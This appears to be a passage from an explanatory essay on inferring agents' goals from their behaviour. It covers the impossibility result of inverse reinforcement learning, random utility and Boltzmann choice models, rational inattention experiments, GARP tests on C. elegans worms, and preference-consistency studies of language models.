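An experimenter limited to one environment can infer less about an agent, even when we know the agent's decision rule. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that holds for any amount of data. If a reward function adds reward when a mouse enters a room and subtracts it, with interest, when the mouse leaves, the mouse has no reason to change its route. Researchers still use varied environments to address such problems. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a learner places another agent in different environments, assuming that this agent is close to optimal in a known way.

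If an agent's rationality is unknown, all 19 experiments can give the wrong answer. Suppose a rational agent stays in a state worth 0.7 rather than take a gamble worth 0.6. An anti-rational agent with the opposite reward function values the state at −0.7 and the gamble at −0.6. It chooses the option with the lower value, so it stays too. The two agents also behave identically in every other environment the experimenter could build.

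Shah, Gundotra and colleagues note in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) that this problem remains even if the agent uses the same decision rule in every environment. That assumption excludes rules that change arbitrarily between environments, but it does not exclude minimising −R, which is as uniform a rule as maximising R.

### Prediction and help

An instrumentalist can reply that it makes no difference which compatible pair we use, because they all lead to the same predictions. The first reviewer argued a practical version of this point: engineers usually infer rewards to imitate an expert's performance, and existing methods often come close enough without recovering the true reward.

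In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations require. No observation could change the relative probability of the two theories, and the same holds for two goal attributions that predict identical behaviour. A physicist could use either theory, but someone building an AI system to satisfy people's preferences can't choose arbitrarily between the attributions, because the system will do different things depending on which it is given.

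A commenter on the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning. He may want it, or he may wish he drank less but be unable to wake up without it. A helper should bring him coffee in the first case and help him cut down in the second. The commenter also worries that, because people who try heroin tend to want more, a system might conclude that everybody wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake.

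In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong describes a preference stance, which divides a system's behaviour into preferences and errors in order to find out what would satisfy it. He models this on Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as rational in order to predict it. Armstrong doesn't regard any division into preferences and errors as a fact about the world. He thinks people find one division natural because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy, which they use both to judge what others want and to predict what they will do. An AI system without that machinery could predict humans perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that "it would not be wrong."

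The post replies to a commenter called Veedrac, who thinks that preferring a happy life to one of pure agony is a fact about a person. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. A temperature scale could give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, but it is still a fact which of two things is hotter. Likewise, R and −R may only be two ways to write down the same preference.

We can find the hot end of an unlabelled thermometer because heat melts ice. To find the sign of a preference, Veedrac's view needs a similar effect of wanting, one we can identify without making an assumption about rationality. Smiles and complaints won't do if we count them as behaviour, because under the reversed pair, a smile can be explained as another mistake. Veedrac appeals instead to our knowledge of which mental states are good and bad, evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't have.

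### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward function or the decision rule that an observer can't deduce from behaviour. They infer that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational even though the theorems apply to human observers too. People also know from experience what it is like to want to win and still blunder, but using that knowledge to interpret someone else assumes that the other person is similar.

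Suppose 99% of chess players choose moves that serve their goals better than random moves would, and we initially think a player is equally likely to want to win or to lose. If he wins consistently, he is 99 times as likely to want to win as to want to lose. More games can confirm that he wins consistently, but they can't raise the ratio above 99.

A system that learns from several human raters can rely on a similar assumption. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each rater a trust score, which is negative for someone who systematically prefers the worse option. If option A is worth 1 more than option B, a rater with a score of 2 chooses A about 88% of the time. Reversing the signs of all the values and scores gives the same 88%, so the ratings can't show which version is right. The system starts by trusting everyone equally, so a reliable majority moves it towards the true ranking,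 but a majority that was systematically wrong would move it towards the reverse.

Shah and colleagues tried two other assumptions in simulations. The first was that the agent is close to optimal. The second was that the observer knows the agent's reward function in some tasks and can learn its decision rule from them. In principle, either assumption removes the ambiguity about the sign. Learning the rule sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one, but using a neural network to imitate planning reduced accuracy much more than learning the agent's errors improved it.

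An observer who knows what kind of mistake an agent makes can even use it to infer the agent's preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards beyond it is larger. An overoptimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which reveals which one it prefers.

### Evidence from inside the agent and from learning

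The theorems are about what follows from a policy, so they don't cover evidence about how an agent produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

When Alice calls Bob's bet at poker, she may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, or from Bob's manner and called when they were bad. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest,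 but nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

Changing a system's internals provides evidence that doesn't depend on labels. If a chess program stores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it starts losing on purpose when we swap the two numbers, then its decision rule doesn't ignore rewards. If its moves also depend on a search through future positions, it isn't just collecting a reward for each move. These experiments count against all three degenerate pairs as accounts of how the program works. But someone can still call the stored numbers penalties and say the program seeks the largest penalty. A mentalist would answer that any number guiding the search like this is a reward, whatever anyone calls it. That is a claim about what wanting is, which further measurements of the program would not settle.

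Observing how the player learns doesn't get around the theorem either, because a complete policy already includes how he responds to lessons. If the losing chess player takes lessons and starts to win, he was probably a poor player who wanted to win, since an expert who wanted to lose would have no reason to play better. This evidence distinguishes the two characters as we ordinarily imagine them, but the same behaviour also fits the reversed pair, which describes a player who wants to lose and whose lessons make him steadily worse at losing.

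To exclude that description, we have to assume that practice tends to bring agents closer to their goals. This assumption is weaker than perfect rationality and yields less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks towards zero. In general, watching such a learner reveals only its preferred action in each state, not how it ranks the others. For the chess player, we would learn that he prefers the move with an 80% chance of winning, but not how much worse he considers the other two. The paper gets general guarantees about the whole reward function by assuming that the learner's choices follow the exponential rule, under which better actions are more probable. Even then, accuracy depends on how often the learner visits each state.

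## Tests that allow for imperfect choice

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any goal fits any policy if the observer allows every decision rule. A theory of error allows only some rules, so it may exclude some behaviour whatever the agent's goal is. Economists and psychologists have proposed many such theories, but a few of the popular ones exclude very little.

### Random tastes

The random utility model attributes the randomness in an agent's choices to the agent's tastes. Suppose Anna has several possible rankings of drinks. Each morning one ranking comes up at random, with fixed probabilities, and she orders the drink it ranks first.

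If the menu never changes, this model fits anything she does. If she orders coffee on 60% of mornings and tea on the rest, we need only assume that she ranks coffee above tea on 60% of mornings. Now suppose the café adds juice. Coffee can be her favourite of the three drinks only on mornings when she also prefers it to tea, so adding juice can't make her order coffee more often. This condition is called regularity. If coffee's share rises from 60% to 65%, no set of rankings with fixed probabilities fits her choices, and we can tell this without knowing her rankings.

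Larger menus allow stricter tests. Suppose Anna orders coffee on 70% of mornings when the only alternative is water, and adding either tea or juice alone lowers this to 50%. Each displaces coffee on 20% of mornings, so together they can displace it on at most 40%, which leaves coffee with at least 30%. If she orders coffee on only 20% of mornings when all four drinks are available, no random utility model fits her choices, even though coffee's share fell each time, as regularity requires. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe a 1978 theorem by Jean-Claude Falmagne that gives the complete list of such conditions. Choices fit some random utility model if and only if they satisfy all of them.

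### A slime mould that broke the rule

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested the choices of *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould. It is a single cell with many nuclei and no brain, and it spreads out to find food. According to National Geographic's *brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the slime moulds split about evenly between two foods. When the experimenters added a third, poorer food, the split between the first two became about 80 to 20.

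If 80% is a share of all the slime moulds, adding an option worse than either food raised one food's share from 50% to 80%, and regularity failed badly. If the figure leaves out the slime moulds that chose the poor food, any rise was smaller, but regularity still failed unless at least 37.5% of all the slime moulds chose the poor food, since 80% of the remaining 62.5% is 50%. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes a similar result for starved slime moulds, which chose the better of two foods much more often when a third food they liked even less was available.

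Researchers call an option like the poor food a decoy. Hemingway and colleagues (2021) cite decoy effects in frogs and fish as well as slime moulds, but note that the conditions that produce them are poorly understood. *Temnothorax* ant colonies resist decoys in some situations when choosing a nest, according to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*.

A violation of regularity refutes the random utility model, but it doesn't show that the animal has no goal. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue that a change in an animal's state can make its choices look irrational. For example, an animal that has been eating from three dishes, one of them poor, may be hungrier than one that has been eating from two good dishes. If hunger affects which good dish an animal prefers, the poor dish will seem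 to have changed the animal's tastes. An experimenter can check this by keeping the animals equally hungry.

BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational* reports that violations can also be the best policy when the availability of food changes. Suppose a mouse can take a small piece of cheese or try for a large one that it may not get. A plate of stale bread might make it try for the large piece more often, because it can fall back on the bread. The mouse wants food throughout and makes no mistakes. The experimenter has wrongly treated the bread as irrelevant, much as an observer of the polite guest might ignore how many apples are left on the tray.

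### Boltzmann choice

The exponential rule that Evans and colleagues used, and that MacDermott and colleagues adapted for their measure, makes a stronger prediction. Economists call it the logit rule and AI researchers call it Boltzmann choice, after a formula in physics. If u(a) is the utility of option a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = e^(α × u(a)) ÷ (the sum of e^(α × u(b)) over every available option b).

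The sum is the same for every option, so it cancels out when we compare two of them:

P(a) ÷ P(b) = e^(α × (u(a) − u(b))).

The right-hand side does not depend on what else is available. If Anna is twice as likely to order coffee as tea, she must still be twice as likely after the café adds or removes other drinks. The rule also links choices between different pairs. If she chooses coffee over tea at odds of 2 to 1, and tea over juice at odds of 3 to 1, she must choose coffee over juice at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. An observer can test both predictions without knowing α or any of the utilities.

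A well-known example shows why the prediction is often wrong. A commuter drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Under Boltzmann choice, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and the commuter is equally likely to take either bus because they are equally good. Each option therefore gets a third, and driving falls from 50% to 33%. But we would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

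A random utility model can describe this commuter's choices. On half the days she wants to drive, and on the other half she wants to take a bus and doesn't care about its colour. The example counts against Boltzmann choice but not against the idea that her tastes vary at random. The economist Gerard Debreu raised an objection of this kind in 1960, and Haile and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption that errors in judging different options are independent. If the commuter overrates the red bus one morning, she will probably overrate the blue one too.

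Economists often deal with this by grouping similar options, so that the commuter chooses first between car and bus, then between bus colours. This brings back the question of what the agent counts as the same option. The observer has to decide that the two buses belong together, but they may not for a commuter whose football team plays in blue.

When we know what each option is worth, choices from a single menu can be enough to rule out Boltzmann choice. Suppose three buttons pay 2, 1 and 0, and utility equals payment. Whatever the value of α, the odds between the first two buttons must equal the odds between the last two. An agent who presses them 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the time fits the rule, because both odds are 2 to 1. An agent who presses them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time doesn't, because the odds are 1.25 to 1 and 4 to 1. If we don't know the utilities, we can choose values that fit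 either agent perfectly.

### Errors that can fit anything

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended these ideas to games in 1995. In their quantal response equilibrium, each player estimates the value of each action, with some random error, based on how often the other players actually make each move. The player then picks the action with the highest estimate. The model fits behaviour in many laboratory games where perfectly rational play is a poor prediction, and some economists proposed making it the new standard of comparison.

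Haile and colleagues proved that a good fit in a single game may be uninformative. For any finite game and any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability, some distribution of errors reproduces that behaviour exactly. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions. It also holds if the errors may depend on one another but must have the same distribution for every action.

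Their construction also works for one person choosing alone. Suppose the train is worth 1 more to Anna than the bus, but she takes the bus on nine days out of ten. We can say that she always judges the train correctly, but overrates the bus by 1.5 on those nine days and underrates it by 13.5 on the tenth. Her errors average zero, because 0.9 × 1.5 equals 0.1 × 13.5. When she overrates the bus, it seems better than the train by 0.5, so she takes it. A different pair of errors would fit if she took the bus on 30% of days, or on 99%.

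Watching her for another thousand days wouldn't help, since the errors can match any frequency. Haile and colleagues add that if the observer doesn't know the payoffs, behaviour in a single game contains no information about them. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result but more surprising, because independent errors that average zero seem sensible to allow for, whereas a decision rule that ignores the agent's goal is odd to believe in.

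Haile and colleagues wanted economists to state which further assumptions about the errors they were relying on, because without such assumptions the model rules out no behaviour. They did not conclude that the model is wrong.

| Assumption about the errors | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| They average zero and are independent across actions | Nothing |
| They are exchangeable, so that we could swap the errors of any two actions without changing the overall distribution | Taking an action with a lower expected payoff more often than one with a higher payoff |
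| Their distribution stays the same when payoffs change | Taking an action less often after its expected payoff alone has risen |
| They follow the exponential rule | All probabilities except those on certain curves, which one value of α traces out |

Exchangeable errors can't explain Anna's bus rides, because she takes the worse option more often. If we assume only that her errors stay the same when payoffs change, we can explain those rides, but we couldn't explain her taking the bus more after the fare went up. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) accepted that the model is testable only if its errors are restricted. They proposed a version that directly requires agents to choose better actions more often, and to choose an action more often as its payoff rises.

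In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) developed a test that doesn't need a formula for the errors. In its simplest form, we observe a player in two games that differ only in payoffs, multiply the change in each action's expected payoff by the change in its probability, and add up the results. The total can't be negative if the errors come from the same distribution in both games. If the bus becomes worse by 1 and Anna takes it 10 percentage points more often, the total is −0.1, and she fails the test.

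Real players often fail the test when researchers hold the error distribution fixed. Haile and colleagues cite a formal test from 2002 that rejected a fixed distribution, and a study of several games in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly. Most studies avoid the problem by estimating a new α for each version of a game. In one game, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected the model with independent, identically distributed errors, but could fit the data after adding a parameter for risk aversion. Risk aversion may be the right explanation, but the extra parameter makes the model compatible with more possible behaviour.

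### Costly attention

Some mistakes come from not looking carefully. A shopper who buys the more expensive of two identical jars may not have noticed the cheaper one. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Caplin (2016) starts from Block and Marschak's 1960 observation that ordinary records of choice do not separate what people want from what they perceive. An experimenter can separate the two by controlling the facts and recording how often a person takes each action when each fact is true.

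Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, used records of this kind to test whether mistakes are a sensible response to the cost of paying attention. They allow almost any cost, including an infinite one for information that the person can't get. Their test has two conditions:

1. **No improving action switches.** Whenever the person chooses an action, no other action would have paid more on average in the same circumstances.
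2. **No improving attention cycles.** The person couldn't have earned more in total by moving the attention she gave to one problem to another, and the other way round.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, and Anna earns 1 for choosing a in state 1 or b in state 2. She chooses a with a probability of 0.6 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. When she chooses a, the probability that she is in state 1 is

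(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6,

so a is the better choice. By the same calculation, b is right 60% of the times she chooses it. Anna passes, although she is wrong four times out of ten, because she makes good use of what little she has noticed.

Now suppose she chooses a with a probability of 0.6 in state 1 and 0.7 in state 2. When she chooses a, state 1 has a probability of only 0.3 ÷ 0.65, or 0.46, so she should have chosen b. When she chooses b, state 1 has a probability of 0.2 ÷ 0.35, or 0.57, so she should have chosen a. She earns 0.45 on average and would earn 0.55 by doing the opposite every time. Inattention cannot explain this, because she has noticed something about the state and uses it in a way that lowers her earnings. An agent who wanted to mismatch the state would pass with the same numbers, so the condition jointly tests whether she has the stated goal and whether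 she uses her information well.

The condition is more demanding when one state is more likely. Suppose state 1 has a probability of 0.75, and Anna chooses a with a probability of 0.7 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. She would pass if the states were equally likely, but here she fails. When she chooses b, the probability that she is in state 1 is 0.225 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.56, so a would have been the better choice. She has some information about the state but doesn't account for how common state 1 is.

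Anna would fail the attention condition if she were right 70% of the time when a correct answer pays 5, and 60% of the time when it pays 95. Her average earnings from the two problems would add up to 3.5 + 57, or 60.5. If she swapped her attention between them, she would earn 3 + 66.5, or 69.5, with the same total effort, however much effort each level of attention takes.

### Counting red balls

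Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tried these tests on students in New York. Each student saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and chose an action whose payoff depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and earned the maximum, but very few did. In the first two experiments described here, the payoffs were points that raised the chance of winning a cash prize, so Dean and Neligh didn't have to guess how much the students valued each extra dollar.

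One experiment was a trap for random utility. The screen had either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability, and one version offered these payoffs:

| Option | 49 red balls | 51 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| a | 50 | 50 |
| b | 40 | 55 |
| c (in half of the rounds) | 100 | 0 |

Without c, a student who doesn't look can take a and get 50. Perfect knowledge would raise her average to only 52.5, so she has little reason to look. With c available, she still gets 50 if she doesn't look, but perfect knowledge would raise her average to 77.5, so she now has a reason to look. Half the time she will find 51 red balls and choose b. Adding c can therefore make b more popular, which violates regularity.

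Dean and Neligh found clear violations of regularity, roughly as we would expect if attention takes effort. This counts against both random utility and signal detection theory, a model from psychology in which people receive a noisy signal whose quality doesn't depend on what is at stake. The students who violated regularity weren't necessarily choosing less sensibly than the others, since they had responded to a good reason to look more closely.

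In another experiment the students had to say which of the two states they were in, and the reward for a correct answer was 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. Here the two conditions are that a student chooses answer a at least as often when it is right as when it is wrong, and does not become less accurate as the reward rises. Dean and Neligh found that 81% of the students showed no significant violation of either condition.

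That figure is weak evidence that the students were pursuing the reward, because a student who tossed a coin every time would also satisfy both conditions. She would choose *a* equally often in both states and be right half the time at every reward. We would have to say that she finds attention not worth the effort at any of these rewards. The test therefore has almost no power against a coin-tosser, in the sense of power used for GARP tests. The students generally became more accurate as the reward rose, which is better evidence that they were pursuing it. This also rules out models in which people have a fixed capacity for attention and always use all of it.

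A narrower theory of attention is easier to refute because it makes more precise predictions. In the most popular version, the effort of attention is proportional to how much it reduces a person's uncertainty, as measured by Shannon entropy. In the task with two states, a student's odds of being right are then e^(reward/κ), where κ is the effort per unit of information, expressed in points. If she is right 60% of the time for 40 points, she should be right 51% of the time for 5 points, 67% for 70 points and 72% for 95 points.

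The students' accuracy typically rose more slowly than this. They also found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, which the Shannon version can't explain, because it makes difficulty depend only on the payoffs. But in an experiment that varied how common each state was, they largely passed the test that Anna failed by ignoring how common state 1 was. Dean and Neligh conclude that people do adjust their attention to incentives, but that the cost of attention doesn't have the Shannon form.

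The test doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy have applied such tests to neural networks that classify images. What the picture actually shows replaces the number of red balls, and the network's label is the action. If a network passes, its errors fit some cost of information, but it needn't contain anything that weighs that cost against accuracy.

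### Inferring goals and biases together

Dean and Neligh paid their students, so they knew what the students were working for. When we don't know the goal, we can assume a particular kind of bias and infer both the goal and the bias from behaviour.

Evans and colleagues did this in the doughnut shop and vegetarian café example. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. A reward worth u that arrives after a delay t has a present value of u ÷ (1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Anna, a meal at the café is worth 10, k is 1, and the café is one minute beyond the doughnut shop. Three minutes before she reaches the shop, the doughnut is worth 6/4, or 1.5, and the meal is worth 10/5, or 2, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and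 the meal only 5, so she gives in.

Without noise, this model rules out the opposite change of mind, in which Anna sets out for the doughnut shop but walks past it to the café, unless she learns something on the way. It also predicts that she will reach the café if she takes a street that avoids the shop, whereas someone who simply prefers doughnuts will turn back. So if we assume that her bias is of this kind, we can test whether she is tempted or just prefers doughnuts.

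If we don't know what kind of bias to expect, we could try to learn it from tasks in which we know the agent's goal, as Shah and colleagues did. We then have to assume that the agent makes the same kind of mistake in the other tasks. More recent papers replace this assumption with another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the agent improves with practice, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) relies on most raters being trustworthy.

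*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, shows what happens when the assumed rule is slightly wrong. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no margin for error. If a mouse blunders once, the observer has to count the blunder as part of what the mouse wants. Assuming Boltzmann choice leaves much more room for error. If a mouse takes the best path most often but doesn't follow the exponential formula, an observer who assumes the formula will get the values of the other paths wrong but can still identify the best one.

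The later results in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) are less reassuring. A very mild mistake about the decision rule can make the inferred reward function very different from the true one. This can happen when some actions are rare. If α is 1 and a mouse takes the wrong turn 1% of the time, we infer that the right turn is worth ln 99, or 4.6, more. If it takes the wrong turn 0.01% of the time, we infer a difference of 9.2. The two mice behave identically on about 99 turns out of 100, yet one seems to care twice as much as the other. Some of the rare mistakes may come from a slippery floor rather than from what the mouse wants.

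This matters a great deal if a helper has to weigh the mouse's preference for one turn against something else, such as how tired the mouse is, but less if we only want to know which turn it prefers.

Researchers who infer rewards often don't test their error models as economists do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a difference in habits that may help explain why. Econometricians treat a model as a set of restrictions that data could contradict, while reinforcement learning researchers treat it as a simulator to run. Boltzmann choice is convenient in a simulator, which can run without anyone checking whether real choices satisfy the model's restrictions, such as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

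### Do models of mistakes have to be realistic?

Behavioural economists build biases like temptation into their models, and often present these models as more realistic than the older theory of perfect maximisers. In *As-if behavioral economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) argue that most of this realism is an illusion. Hyperbolic discounting adds a parameter to a utility function and has the agent maximise the result, so Anna would have to do more arithmetic at the doughnut shop than a perfectly rational shopper. Berg and Gigerenzer consider such models almost certainly wrong as descriptions of what goes on in people's heads. In their view, behavioural economists defend these models with the same "as if" that Friedman used for the billiard player, and adjust parameters to fit people's choices when they should be finding out how people choose.

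Gigerenzer is best known for studying heuristics, simple rules that people might follow, such as taking the first acceptable flat. In *Behavioural and Heuristic Models are As-If Models Too*, Ivan Moscati replies that several models of heuristics also describe steps too demanding for people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously. He doesn't think this is a reason to give them up. He regards all these models as accounts of the choices people make, not of the mechanism behind them. He rejects both mentalism and behaviourism, and defends as-if models with a form of antirealism that he says goes beyond traditional instrumentalism.

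Suppose the temptation model predicts all of Anna's walks, but a camera shows that she decides at the shop door by checking for a queue. Berg and Gigerenzer would conclude that the model doesn't explain what she does. Moscati could keep the model as a summary of her choices. But the temptation model and the queue rule also predict different choices. If somebody arranges a long queue outside the shop, k stays the same, so the temptation model still predicts that she will buy a doughnut, while the queue rule predicts that she will go on to the café.

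Berg and Gigerenzer's complaint about extra parameters applies even if we care only about choices. If we estimate k once and hold it fixed, our prediction of Anna's next walk can be wrong. But if we estimate a new k for every walk, as many studies of games do with α, we can account for her choice whether she visits the doughnut shop or the café.

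## What consistency tests find in worms, people and language models

A GARP test has no parameter that the researcher can re-estimate after each choice. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, gave such a test to these microscopic worms, which have 302 neurons, and the worms passed. The more easily something without a goal could also pass, the less this result tells us about whether the worms have one.

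### Worms between two foods

*C. elegans* eats bacteria, which it swallows by contracting its throat. Katzen and colleagues clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid. One stream carried a bacterium on which worms grow quickly, and the other carried a bacterium of medium quality. The worm could swing its head into either stream, and electrodes recorded how many contractions, or pumps, it made in each.

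Katzen and colleagues treated pumps as money. If bacteria are half as dense, a worm needs twice as many pumps to swallow the same number, so the price of a food is 1 divided by its density. No worm had a fixed number of pumps to spend, so the analysis used the share of its pumps that each worm made in each food. A worm that makes 60% of its pumps in a stream of density 2 and 40% in a stream of density 1 "buys" 1.2 units of the first food and 0.4 of the second.

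The experiment used seven pairs of food densities. Each of the 203 worms was tested on only one pair, for 12 minutes, because feeding for longer might have changed its appetite. About half of the worms had spent the previous day on a plate with both foods. Katzen and colleagues averaged the choices of the 6 to 28 worms in each condition.

At equal densities the worms preferred the better food, and those with a day's experience preferred it more strongly. When the better food was dilute enough, both groups made most of their pumps in the stream of worse food. Neither group's averages violated GARP. Katzen and colleagues also found no violations in 100 million simulated sets of results that allowed for sampling error.

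### How easily a random chooser passes

If a chooser picks each of the seven shares at random, the choices satisfy GARP 87% of the time, so the test has a power of 13%. If we start with even odds between a perfect maximiser and a random chooser, a pass raises the probability of a maximiser from 50% to only 53%.

A stricter version of the test uses 11 budgets, and a random chooser passes it only 6% of the time. William Harbaugh, a co-author of the worm study, had used it with children in a 2001 study. Katzen and colleagues didn't run the worms on it. Instead they fitted a curve to the worms' choices on the seven budgets, used it to predict their choices on the 11, and estimated that the predicted choices had at least a 98% chance of passing. The estimate assumes that the curve also holds for pairs of densities no worm had faced.

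Averaging weakens the evidence further. The 87% is for one random choice on each budget, but many random worms average close to half their pumps in each stream. A large enough group of random worms would therefore pass, even on the stricter set, just as the shopper who always spends half her money on each fruit does, although no worm in the group ranked the foods.

Gary Becker made the related point in 1962 that demand falls as the price rises even if shoppers choose at random rather than by preference. If shoppers with 8 to spend choose at random along their budget lines, they buy between 0 and 8 apples when an apple costs 1, or 4 on average. When an apple costs 2, they buy 2 on average.

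The worms also obeyed this law of demand. When Katzen and colleagues offered a single food at various densities, doubling the density roughly quadrupled the amount a worm ate. But a worm that pumped at the same rate at every density would have eaten twice as much when the density doubled, so it would also have obeyed the law.

The worms clearly weren't choosing at random, because the share of pumps they made in the better food rose as that food became relatively denser. This pattern is enough to explain why they passed. When there are only two goods, every violation of GARP includes two choices that directly contradict each other. In each such pair, the chooser spends a smaller share on a good when it is relatively cheaper. Anna did this by spending 75% of her money on oranges when they were the more expensive fruit and 25% when they were the cheaper one. A worm can't make this mistake if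 it spends more time in a food whenever that food becomes relatively denser, and many simple ways of steering towards food would have that effect.

### One smell or two foods

In the first round of reviews published by eLife, one reviewer of the paper by Katzen and colleagues suspected that the better food gives off more of some attractive smell. A worm that moved its head towards the stronger smell would choose consistently without weighing one good against another. The reviewer also doubted that the worms had a budget in the usual sense, because they couldn't know how long the meal would last.

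The published paper gives some evidence against the single-smell explanation. The medium-quality bacterium releases more of the known attractive compounds than the better one, along with a compound that kills worms and may repel them. Worms also pumped more slowly in a food they hadn't grown up on, especially the worse one, but equally fast in either food once it was familiar. Katzen and colleagues conclude that the two foods differ in kind for the worm, not just in strength.

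Another reviewer worried that the prices might be inaccurate. The researchers estimated the density of the bacteria from the cloudiness of the liquid, which is proportional to density only when there are few bacteria. A reading of 3 may therefore not mean 30 times as much food as a reading of 0.1. Such errors would shift the budget lines, but they would undermine the fitted utility function more than the GARP result. As long as the seven pairs stay in the same order from relatively sparse to relatively dense, the worms' rising share still rules out a violation.

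Katzen and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. Worms pumped at about the same rate in both streams, so their choices depended on how long they kept their heads in each. One pair of sensory neurons, called AWC, becomes active when food disappears. It also responded when the experimenters switched from the better food to the worse one, fast enough to affect a single swing of the head. Earlier experiments had shown that activating AWC cuts such swings short. So AWC may help keep the head in the better stream by ending its visits to the worse one early.

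Mutant worms in which the AWC neurons and a second pair of neurons were faulty still preferred the better food, but a day's experience no longer detectably changed their preference. However, across the seven pairs of densities, AWC's activity had no significant correlation with the fitted utility values or with the worms' choices. With only seven points, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and one reviewer thought there seemed to be one between AWC's activity and the experienced worms' choices.

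### Scores for individual people

In a typical experiment with people, each person faces every budget, so one person's choices can contradict each other. Researchers can then use Afriat's efficiency index to compare individuals or groups. Katzen and colleagues mention a study that used it to measure how much less consistent people's choices are after damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, behind the forehead. In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues applied revealed preference tests to a large sample of Dutch people.

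Such comparisons are informative about individuals only if a person who takes the test twice gets similar scores, a question Nitsch and colleagues examined in 2022. There is some reason to doubt that scores are this stable, because the index depends on the single worst contradiction. Suppose Anna chooses carelessly 5% of the time. In a test with 11 budgets, she has a 43% chance of making at least one careless choice. If she takes the test twice, there is a 49% chance that she will slip in one sitting but not in the other. Not every slip causes a contradiction, but a bad one can lower her score a lot without any change in what she wants. The average score of a thousand people like her would vary much less.

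### Language models with budgets and ladders

Language models can do better than people on these tests. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and fairly few budgets, and, as with the worms, splitting every budget evenly would have earned a perfect score. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling models to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made them satisfy GARP much less often.

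In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and fitted a utility function to the answers. They found that larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences, with fewer cycles. For comparison, a model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices among three options are cycles.

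Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. For example, a model that prefers a clean lake to a new library should also prefer an even cleaner lake to the library. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making 100 ladders of seven steps. They compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, putting the step first in half of the trials.

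Each ladder and statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the steps get better. On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of curves passed. Yet the models nearly always ranked the steps correctly when comparing them directly, choosing the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97% of the time. So a model could choose the fifth step over the fourth, the fourth over the library, and the library over the fifth, the same kind of cycle as Anna's with coffee, tea and juice.

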